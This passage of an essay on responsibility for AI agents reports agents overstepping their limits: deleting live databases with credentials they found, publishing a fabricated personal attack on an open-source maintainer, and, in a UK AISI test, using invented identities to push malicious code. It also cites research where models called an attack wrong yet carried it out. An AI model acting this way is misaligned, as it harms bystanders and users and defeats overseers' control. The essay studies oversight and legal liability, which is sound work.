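Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees said the company treated its AI tools as "an extension of an operator", meaning the engineer at the controls, and gave them the same permissions. A second person would normally have had to approve the change, but nobody did. Amazon said Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The published accounts don't show whether the engineer saw a prompt before the reported deletion, so it is impossible to judge how much the engineer could have known.

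Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script could have misused the same access. But an engineer who is allowed to delete a live environment would rarely do so to fix a problem, so giving an agent the same permission creates a different risk.

The phrase "user error" also doesn't identify which user made the mistake. One engineer used the access, another person may have configured it, and Amazon decided that agents should inherit their users' permissions. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that the cause was wider than one engineer's carelessness. Blaming the user without mentioning this possible wider cause risks making the engineer what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

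After a series of outages, Amazon's retail business also planned to have senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes (Ars Technica, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, 2026). Amazon has said only one of those incidents involved AI (Fortune, 2026). Requiring sign-off brings back a second person, but He and colleagues' results suggest that many sign-offs will be silent approvals unless the senior engineers get more time to read.

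### Control exercised in advance

Sometimes the user has no chance to intervene during the run. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

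The agent had been doing routine work in a test environment when a login failed. It searched other files and found an access token, a code that works like a password for software. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also let its holder delete anything in the company's account with its hosting provider, Railway. The agent used the token to delete a storage volume that held the live data.

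Nobody at PocketOS had asked for a deletion, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation. The agent later listed the safety rules it had broken, and Crane treated the list as a confession. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can generate a plausible explanation after the fact.

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Abdelwahab accepted part of the criticism on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Narrower tokens existed, but the setup process didn't make clear which to choose. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same request from a program deleted the volume immediately. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

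PocketOS could have prevented the deletion by using a token with fewer permissions or storing the token where the agent couldn't reach it. But Railway was better placed to do so, because it knew what each token could do and could add the delay for every customer at once. A delay is also more reliable than an approval prompt, because it works even when the permissions are wrong and nobody is watching.

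People therefore exercise much of their control over a coding agent before it starts work, when they decide what it can reach and which actions can be undone. The person who makes these decisions may not be the one using the agent. Anthropic reports that administrators at Garner Health, a healthcare company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Each employee still starts the agent and gives it instructions, but the administrators have already decided that a classifier will answer most of the agent's approval prompts.

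## The agent that attacked a software maintainer, and the person who ran it

Unlike Grigorev and Crane, who lost data to agents they had chosen to use, Scott Shambaugh was targeted by a stranger's agent. In February 2026 he turned down code it had submitted, and it published an article attacking his character. The stranger later came forward anonymously and denied having ordered the attack.

### A rejected pull request

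Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. Coding agents had been sending the project so much poor code that its maintainers made a rule that new code needs a human in the loop who can show that they understand it. Shambaugh explains the rule in the first of four blog posts about the incident, which is copied in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

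The agent used the name MJ Rathbun and had its own account on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. It ran on OpenClaw, a program released about two weeks earlier that lets people run agents on their own computers with little oversight. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the account's profile openly displayed the crab and lobster emoji popular with OpenClaw users.

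The agent proposed a small speed improvement that the maintainers had labelled a "good first issue". In his second post, Shambaugh says he had spent longer describing this task than it would have taken him to do it, because he wanted a beginner to learn from it. He closed the agent's pull request on Tuesday 10 February.

The agent replied with a link to a 1,100-word article on its own blog, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The article accused Shambaugh of prejudice and claimed he felt threatened by competition. The agent had searched the internet for personal information about him and mixed invented details with real ones.

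Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations from him that an AI tool had made up, and later retracted the article. The maintainers eventually decided that the speed improvement was too fragile to be worth adding, so they would have rejected it whoever had written it.

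### What the operator admitted

In this case the operator is the person who set the agent up and kept it running. Shambaugh quotes the operator's statement at length in the fourth post, reprinted by the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told the agent to find bugs, fix them and open pull requests.

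The agent ran on a sealed-off virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Scheduled jobs prompted the agent to check for replies, look for new projects and answer comments.

The operator said they supervised the agent through messages of five to ten words, such as "what code did you fix?" When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had also told the agent to blog often, so that they could read about its work instead of getting messages from it. They therefore checked on the agent mainly by reading what it had already published.

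OpenClaw agents load a personality file called SOUL.md at the start of each session. MJ Rathbun's file began by calling the agent a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." Its one rule was not to be an asshole or leak private information, with everything else "fair game". The agent could edit the file, as OpenClaw's default version invites agents to do. The operator didn't know when two of the more combative lines were added, and said the agent had earlier spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

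When the agent reported angry reactions to its article, the operator says their only reply was that it should "act more professional". The agent posted an apology but left the article online. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the article appeared and hasn't explained why. The operator's own apology, quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, was conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The account went quiet around the time Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down.

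### How autonomous was it?

Much of this story comes from one anonymous person with an obvious interest in telling it well. Some of it can be checked.

| Claim | Source | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The account was active day and night for 59 hours, and the article appeared 8 hours in | GitHub activity data that Shambaugh published | Very far |
| Software wrote the article | Its style, its invented facts and the speed of the research | Far |
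| The personality file is genuine | Matching copies from the operator and the agent, though the agent's copy lacks the last lines | Moderately |
| Nobody ordered the article or read it first | The operator's statement and a comment by the agent | Not very far |
| The operator sent only short messages | The operator's statement | Not very far |

In his third post, Shambaugh treats the 59 hours of regular activity as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. That pattern rules out one person typing everything. But the operator had scheduled the agent's work, so the pattern would be the same whether or not the operator also told it to attack him. GitHub has no record of private messages between the operator and the agent.

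The matching copies of the personality file are similarly weak evidence, because the operator could post to the agent's blog and might have supplied both copies. The agent's comment mentions guidance that came only after the incident, which supports the operator's account, but the comment is confused, since it also claims that the agent deployed itself. The operator's denial contains "I did tell it what to say", presumably with a "not" missing.

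Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. He thinks the apology and the lack of further attacks make deliberate trolling less likely. But the operator stayed anonymous and waited days to come forward, and people do pose as agents. He cites a study estimating that humans were behind 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

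Daniel Feenberg, a reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. He is right that the operator's messages to the agent would be the best evidence. The operator could publish them, but could edit them first. The AI companies' records would be harder to fake, but they are spread across several companies because the operator kept switching models.

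Shambaugh thinks the exact answer matters little, since easy, untraceable harassment is a threat either way. That is true for future victims, but the answer matters a great deal for judging the operator. If the operator ordered the article, this was ordinary harassment with a new tool, and the operator is clearly to blame.

### Responsibility for an act nobody ordered

Suppose the 75% case is true. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn as they run create a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to roughly predict its behaviour and change it. If a machine rewrites its own rules while it works, neither its maker nor its user can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to blame them, and that society must either accept the gap or give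 up such machines.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He asked who deserves the blame if a weapon commits what would be a war crime. The programmers may have warned that it could choose badly. The commander didn't choose the target. The machine can't be punished in any meaningful sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that fighting a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for each death, so armies shouldn't use such weapons.

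MJ Rathbun looks like a good example for both philosophers. The operator probably didn't predict the article, and the agent may have written some of the lines that led to it.

One possible reply draws on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, under which someone who understood the system beforehand can be responsible for what it does later. The idea comes from an older argument about cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to avoid a pedestrian but is still to blame, because they were sober when they decided to drink and drive.

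The operator made several choices of this kind. They gave the agent a blog and let it publish without review, told it to answer critics without asking first, and ran it with a personality file that encouraged it to push back. They let the agent rewrite the file and apparently didn't keep track of the changes. The file was a page of plain English, unlike the inner workings of a neural network, and the operator could have read it in two minutes.

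Tracing runs into difficulty when nobody could reasonably have foreseen the result at the time of the earlier choice, as the philosopher Manuel Vargas argued in 2005. OpenClaw was new, and Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack like this one. The operator could fairly say they had never imagined a researched attack on a named volunteer, but they didn't need to foresee that particular article. An agent told to hold strong opinions and not to back down, writing in public about its dealings with real people, was likely to insult somebody sooner or later. The operator was careless about that risk, which is a fault, though a less serious one than planning the attack.

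The excuse also applied only for a short time. Once the agent had reported the reaction to its article, the operator knew what it had done and could have removed the article and switched the agent off, so there was no responsibility gap during the six days that followed.

A responsibility gap might remain with a more careful operator. Someone could read the personality file every day and approve every post, and their agent could still find another way to harm a stranger. Blaming that operator would be harsh, particularly as the model's developer and OpenClaw's designers made choices too, and a lone user could become a moral crumple zone for all of them. Someone would still have a duty to stop the agent and put things right for the stranger, even if the operator weren't to blame.

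### Employers and animal owners

Employers are often liable for acts they never ordered. In 1862 an English court held a London bus company liable when its driver pulled across a rival's bus and damaged it. The company had given its drivers written orders not to obstruct other buses, but the driver was still doing his job, though badly. The same reasoning could apply to MJ Rathbun's operator, who had assigned the agent to reply to maintainers and blog about the work.

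The operator had more control over the agent than an employer has over an employee. They could rewrite its personality, take away its accounts or shut it down in seconds, without notice. The agent itself posted a comment arguing that the employment comparison is unfair to operators, because a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate but an operator can do little beyond adding a note to the prompt. An employer can usually count on an adult employee to know that publishing a personal attack is wrong, and the employee shares the blame for doing it. The operator had no one to share the blame with in that way, so the comparison makes them look less responsible than they were.

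Animals are a closer comparison in one respect, because a dog acts on its own but can't be held to account. Traditional English and American law treated a dog's keeper leniently until the keeper knew the dog was dangerous, which is where the phrase "one free bite" comes from. Anyone who kept a tiger had to pay for any harm it did, however carefully they had built the cage.

Under the dog rule, MJ Rathbun's operator might escape responsibility for the article but not for leaving it online. The tiger rule would hold them responsible for both. An agent that can publish to the whole internet and edit the file that guides its behavior seems closer to the tiger, though most such agents will never hurt anybody. Unlike a dog's owner, though, an agent's operator can remove aggressive traits by editing a text file.

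### Five duties

Shambaugh's first problem was that he didn't know whom to complain to. He had to ask on his blog for the agent's owner to come forward, and suggested that they could prove ownership anonymously by sending him a secret code and then posting the same code from one of the agent's accounts. An operator should therefore be identifiable, at least to someone with the authority to demand a name.

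An operator's duty to be reachable is separate from giving their name, because a person can answer complaints under a pseudonym and knowing someone's name doesn't ensure that they will answer. Anyone who wrote to MJ Rathbun reached the agent, which passed some comments on to its operator, who told it to deal with them itself. The operator could have met this duty by providing a contact address that a human reads.

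The third duty is to check on the agent at intervals. How often depends on how fast harm spreads, and a personal attack can spread in hours. Even with daily checks, the operator might have found the article only after thousands of people had read it. It would be safer to hold any post that names a person as a draft until the operator has read it. That might mean one or two approvals a day, few enough to avoid the fatigue that Anthropic measured in people facing dozens of approval prompts in a session.

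An operator also has to be able and willing to stop the agent. MJ Rathbun's operator could stop it at any time. Stopping an agent doesn't require deleting the evidence of what it did, and Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account's history online as a public record.

The last and most demanding duty here is to repair the harm. Removing or correcting the article would have been a start, followed by an apology that didn't begin with "if". An anonymous apology can't do much to restore someone's reputation, because readers can't judge how credible the person retracting the charge is.

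### Identifiers that lead back to a person

Several researchers want agents to carry an identifier. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes attaching one to some of an agent's outputs, so that an investigator could link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose giving one to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. They think identifiers are most justified where an agent could have a large effect, for example by moving money or by contacting real people, which was most of what MJ Rathbun did.

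Ordinary login credentials already do part of this job. GitHub could tell that the same account had opened the pull request and posted the reply. But as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) explains, these credentials can't link an agent's actions on one service to its actions on another, or a subagent to the agent that created it.

*AICID* (2026) is the proposal that best fits this case. It would give each AI system that writes scientific papers an identifier. A person would have to register the system by logging in with an ORCID, the identifier many human researchers already use. The record would name that person, the model and the date of creation. The person would decide whether to keep the identifier when the model changes, so switching models every few days needn't break the link to whoever is responsible. If GitHub had required something similar, Shambaugh or a court would have known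 where to start looking for the operator.

MJ Rathbun's operator might not have registered voluntarily. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that people who run agents will generally prefer that their agents' actions be hard to trace to them. It compares one solution to the rules that require banks to verify their customers. A voluntary scheme would mostly attract careful operators, whom victims least need to trace. Websites would therefore have to require identifiers and find a way to spot agents that pose as people. The technology isn't ready yet. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged identity schemes for agents too new to assess, and *AI Identity* (2026) found no technical standard that covers every step when agents delegate work to one another.

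Privacy is a serious objection to publicly linking agents to their owners. People contribute to open-source software under pseudonyms for good reasons, including fear of an employer or a government, and a public link would remove that protection from anyone who uses an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also warns that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users. People were so angry at MJ Rathbun's operator that Shambaugh kept the clues he had found to the operator's location to himself, to avoid a witch hunt.

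A compromise could work like a licence plate, which anybody can read but only certain authorities can trace to the owner. GitHub or an independent registry could hold an operator's name, pass on complaints, and release the name only on a court order. The operator would then have been reachable at once, and identifiable if Shambaugh had sued. This wouldn't protect a dissident whose government controls the courts, and the registry would attract hackers, so it seems better to require registration only for agents that publish, spend money or contact strangers, and not for those that only edit files on their owner's laptop.

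### The AI Security Institute's test

Five months later, a professional operator had a similar problem. This operator was an organisation, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise for agents on a simulated network 122 times across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs acted against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

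AISI did far better than MJ Rathbun's operator at stopping the agent and repairing the damage. It ended every run within an hour of the first alert. It then notified GitHub and the others affected, helped GitHub remove what the agent had left behind, and published an account under its own name a week after the discovery. It also asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the incident.

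AISI's checking was much weaker. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. Nobody had built monitoring for the test itself.

AISI's explanation is mostly about its own choices. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It hadn't told them to leave real people alone because it hadn't thought such instructions necessary. In some runs, a faulty setup made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider. Under the tracing condition, this mistake counts more heavily against AISI than a similar one would against a hobbyist, because knowing what models can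 do is AISI's job.

Anthropic first responded by calling for a broader discussion of how to test capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) noted that the model had been running without safeguards and with internet access that AISI had deliberately granted. Both points are accurate, and both direct attention to the tester. By October, Anthropic was also examining its own product, and its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI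 Test* (2026).

AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) also studied the model in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They restarted the task in a simulation just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly, the model increasingly answered that an attack would hurt a real person and was out of bounds, but it still attacked in every sample when they let it continue the task. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 samples out of 25.

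The experiment suggests that a plain prohibition, which AISI had left out in July, helps a great deal but isn't enough on its own. It also casts doubt on supervising an agent by asking it questions, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, because an agent may say that an action would be harmful and then take it anyway. Nobody knows which model wrote the article about Shambaugh, but Järviniemi and colleagues found this mismatch between answers and actions in six of the seven models they compared.

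The institute and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behave better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The models may be better trained, or they may more often recognise a test. Järviniemi and colleagues think this recognition may account for part of the improvement in one recent Anthropic model. If so, an operator can learn less than it seems from good test results about how an unsupervised agent will treat a stranger.

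## Who answers for a software agent in law

Scott Shambaugh got only an anonymous, conditional apology from the person who ran the agent MJ Rathbun. If he had known whom to sue, a court might have ordered that person to pay damages. It couldn't have ordered the agent to pay, because software owns nothing and isn't a legal person. Courts therefore have to connect an agent's act to a person or a company. The connection is fairly clear when an agent buys something, but less clear when it harms a stranger or enters a website whose owner has told it to stay out.

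### Purchases that nobody reviewed

Suppose a café owner tells an agent to reorder paper cups whenever stock runs low. One night the agent orders 40,000 cups, instead of the usual 4,000, from a supplier's sales software, and nobody at either business sees the order until morning.

In most of the United States, software agents can form a binding contract without human review. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program used to start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Under Section 14, which is reproduced in the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting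 terms. A program can also form a contract with a person who has reason to know that their action will complete the deal.

Section 14 prevents the café owner from escaping the contract just because no human read it. Section 9 determines whose contract it is by attributing an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. In their comments, the drafters treated the program as a tool and its user as responsible for the results. They also expected that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition.

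Section 10 allows an individual to cancel a transaction after making a mistake with somebody else's program, if the program gave no chance to correct it and the individual acts promptly. This protects a shopper who types 40,000 by accident, but probably not the café owner, whose own agent made the mistake.

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), covers who answers for an automated system's actions, including unexpected ones. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated action, such as requiring a person to confirm any order above $1,000. Without an agreed procedure, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and UNCITRAL adds that an unexpected outcome is not enough by itself to change this.

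Under Article 8, the supplier can't rely on the order if the café owner couldn't reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the owner didn't expect it. If the café has ordered 4,000 cups a month for years, the supplier's records suggest a mistake. A supplier dealing with a new customer would have no such warning. This rule seems to divide the risk better than holding the owner to every order, but it has no legal force until a country enacts it.

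It is also hard to establish what the supplier "knew" if its side of the deal was automated too. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price and the exchange reversed them. The majority asked what the programmer on the winning side had known or believed, found that he hadn't known of any mistake, and ruled against the exchange. That approach suits a language model less well than a program with fixed rules, because nobody wrote a rule about the price of cups that a judge could examine.

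### Air Canada's chatbot

A business may also have to pay for what its software tells a customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after their grandmother's death, and a chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that they could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's staff later refused because its policy didn't allow retroactive claims. Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, asking for C$880.

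In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for its chatbot's information. Rivers (2024), the tribunal member who decided the case, took this as a suggestion that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" (also quoted in Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada’s remarkable denial of liability regarding misinformation*). He rejected the suggestion because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Another page of the site stated the correct policy, but he saw no reason why a customer should have to check one page against another. He awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

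The legal ground in the case was negligent misrepresentation, although people often describe it as holding a company to its chatbot's promise. Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, so an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the facts made it easy to assign responsibility, because Air Canada chose the chatbot, put it on its own site and knew the right answer.

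### Carelessness in running an agent

A stranger harmed by a software agent usually has no contract with anyone involved and generally has to prove negligence. They must show that someone owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person, and so caused the harm. In California, according to the state's Senate Judiciary Committee, people are responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person.

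For someone running an agent, the carelessness could lie in giving it too much access, failing to check on it, or leaving it on after a complaint. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the standard as a comparison. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss.

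Alexey Grigorev, whose course platform was deleted, had saved at most $120 a year by running two websites in one setup. Suppose that separating them would have prevented a 1% yearly chance of a $50,000 loss to his students. The expected loss is $500 a year, so a reasonable person would have paid the $120. At a chance of 0.1%, the expected loss is only $50 and the saving looks sensible. The answer depends on the probability of a loss, and nobody has a good estimate of that for most kinds of agent failure. Published incidents at least make it harder to argue that a failure was unforeseeable. Someone whose agent attacks a volunteer in 2027 will have less of an excuse than the person who ran MJ Rathbun had in early 2026.

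Agency law covers people who agree to act for somebody else, called the principal. Some of its rules also work well for software agents. A principal is bound by deals within the agent's instructions, and by deals that the principal's own conduct led an outsider to think were authorised. A principal who learns of an unauthorised deal and keeps the benefit is also bound. In much the same way, a café owner whose software orders cups without authorisation accepts the order by opening the boxes and using the cups.

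The rules on injuries transfer less well to software. An employer is liable when an employee carelessly injures someone at work, but software can't be careless in the legal sense. It also can't agree to act for anyone, owe loyalty or pay its share of damages. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, therefore classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Someone who hires a plumber usually isn't liable for the plumber's carelessness, but an injured person can sue the plumber. Nobody can sue a software agent, so the case for giving the person running it the same protection is weaker.

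If the law treats the agent as an instrument, a person can still be held liable, but the victim must show a human mistake or a defective product. If both the user and the developer were careful, the victim may get nothing. Courts could close this gap by making users liable for an agent's conduct as though it were an employee's, and judging that conduct by what a careful person would have done in the agent's place. Some users who had done nothing wrong would have to pay, but they could insure against this, and the victim usually couldn't.

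### The defence that California removed

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added this rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46, quoted here from FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. It would include a robotaxi, a coding agent and Air Canada's chatbot. The section makes no exception for hobbyists, so it also applies to private individuals.

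The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow but targeted. It removes a defence without creating new liability, so the victim still has to prove negligence or another ground for the claim. Amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain available (California Legislature floor analysis, 2025). A defendant can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person or entity was at fault.

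The argument about foreseeability could revive much of the old defence. MJ Rathbun's operator couldn't defend themselves in a Californian court just by saying that the agent wrote the article by itself. But they could argue, from nearly the same facts, that no reasonable person would have expected an agent with those instructions to research and attack a volunteer. This second argument is an improvement because it raises questions about the operator's own conduct that a court ought to examine, such as what the personality file contained and why nobody read the posts.

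AB 316 also doesn't divide liability among the developer, a company that modified the model and the user. A jury could presumably split the fault by percentage, as the Miami jury did between Tesla and the driver, but it couldn't assign the agent a share, because the agent is neither a person nor an entity. A user might then blame the model's developer, who might blame the user's instructions, and whoever holds the logs would have an advantage in that dispute.

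### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, have been fighting since November 2025 over whether the customer or the agent's maker is the one entering a shop when a customer sends an agent there. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an optional assistant that can find and buy products.

*Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains how Perplexity's assistant works. The user gives it a task on Amazon's site. It takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which analyse them and send back directions for navigating the page. The user's browser then communicates with Amazon. Perplexity's servers choose the steps, but on the facts before the court they never contacted Amazon directly.

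Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told it that its AI products weren't authorised to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person and of refusing to stop when asked.

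Amazon considered Perplexity an intruder, regardless of what Perplexity's customers had agreed to. Perplexity replied that its assistant does what the customer asks, in the customer's browser and account, so the visit is the customer's. It also accused Amazon of suppressing a rival product that weakened Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

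Amazon won an initial order against Perplexity on 9 March 2026, when Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" of unauthorised access and barred the company from using AI agents on Amazon's systems. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 appeal ruling against a company that had kept using Facebook through its users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. About a week later, two judges of the federal Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit put her order on hold, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

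On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the hacking law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" as a person. They wrote that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Because the user's browser sent the requests, it was "the user who ‘accessed’ Amazon’s computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). In the judges' view, the court in *Power Ventures* had focused on authorisation and largely assumed that the company had gained access.

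The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals for shopping with an AI browser. But they limited their ruling to these facts and this kind of law. They did not decide whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the assistant's actions "in other contexts, including tort claims" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

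The ruling is a sensible reading of a criminal statute but a poor general test of who is responsible for an agent. Suppose another company's agent buys the same kettle at the same shopper's request, but through a browser on the company's own servers. The company's computers would then contact Amazon, and Ropes & Gray think a court might decide that case differently. Yet the shopper would have the same control over the purchase, and the company would have the same control over the software.

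Perplexity's victory also leaves its customers more exposed, because if the user is the visitor, the user may be the one who breaks Amazon's terms. The law professor Eric Goldman raises this in comments published with McCarthy's analysis, and a footnote in the ruling preserves Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon would probably close a customer's account before suing, but losing an account can be a serious penalty for someone who depends on it.

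Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. In it, Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that server evidence contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If the disputed statement concerns which computers contacted Amazon, the contradiction could undermine the fact on which the August ruling rests.

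By then Amazon was also relying on contract. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and told shoppers that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. Amazon said Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, saying these should work openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

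The comparison with delivery apps supports a duty for agents to identify themselves, which would also have helped Shambaugh. It is less convincing support for a right to exclude agents, because a delivery app offers a restaurant's food under the app's own name, while Comet's user is already Amazon's customer and could ask a friend to place the order.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

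These American cases are mostly about who pays after something has gone wrong. The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead assigns duties in advance, mainly to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The Act uses "operator" for both, as well as for importers, distributors and some manufacturers, so the term doesn't distinguish providers from deployers.

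The strictest duties concern high-risk systems, a category that includes AI used in recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and the safety of power or water supplies. Suppose a staffing firm in Lyon uses an agent to sort job applications. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it misbehaves, disregard its output and stop it safely. Article 26 then gives the firm, as deployer, its own duties:

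- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system and, if it may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, suspend its use and inform the provider and the regulator;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

If the agent began rejecting nearly every applicant over 50, the overseer would need to notice the pattern and have the authority to halt the sorting, even if that delayed a client's order. Requiring this authority is valuable because an employee who sees a problem but must ask a sales manager before stopping the system is likely to become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent.

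Article 14 also requires a design that helps overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The evidence on approval prompts suggests that awareness won't be enough. The firm would do better to check a sample of rejected applications each week and record how often its overseers disagree with the agent.

Under the Act, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts. The Lyon firm therefore has time to prepare, but data protection and discrimination law already apply to it.

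A private person running an agent may fall outside the duties in Article 26 for two reasons. A hobbyist acting for personal, non-professional purposes isn't a deployer, and an agent that writes code and blog posts isn't normally a high-risk system, even when a professional runs it. MJ Rathbun's operator, who described the project as a social experiment, would probably have been exempt on both grounds.

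The first ground is less secure if the agent publishes things. A Swedish woman put information about her fellow parish volunteers on a public website, and in 2003 the EU's Court of Justice held that she couldn't rely on a similar exemption for household activities in data protection law. A court might read the AI Act's exemption the same way, and data protection law could apply to the hobbyist in any case.

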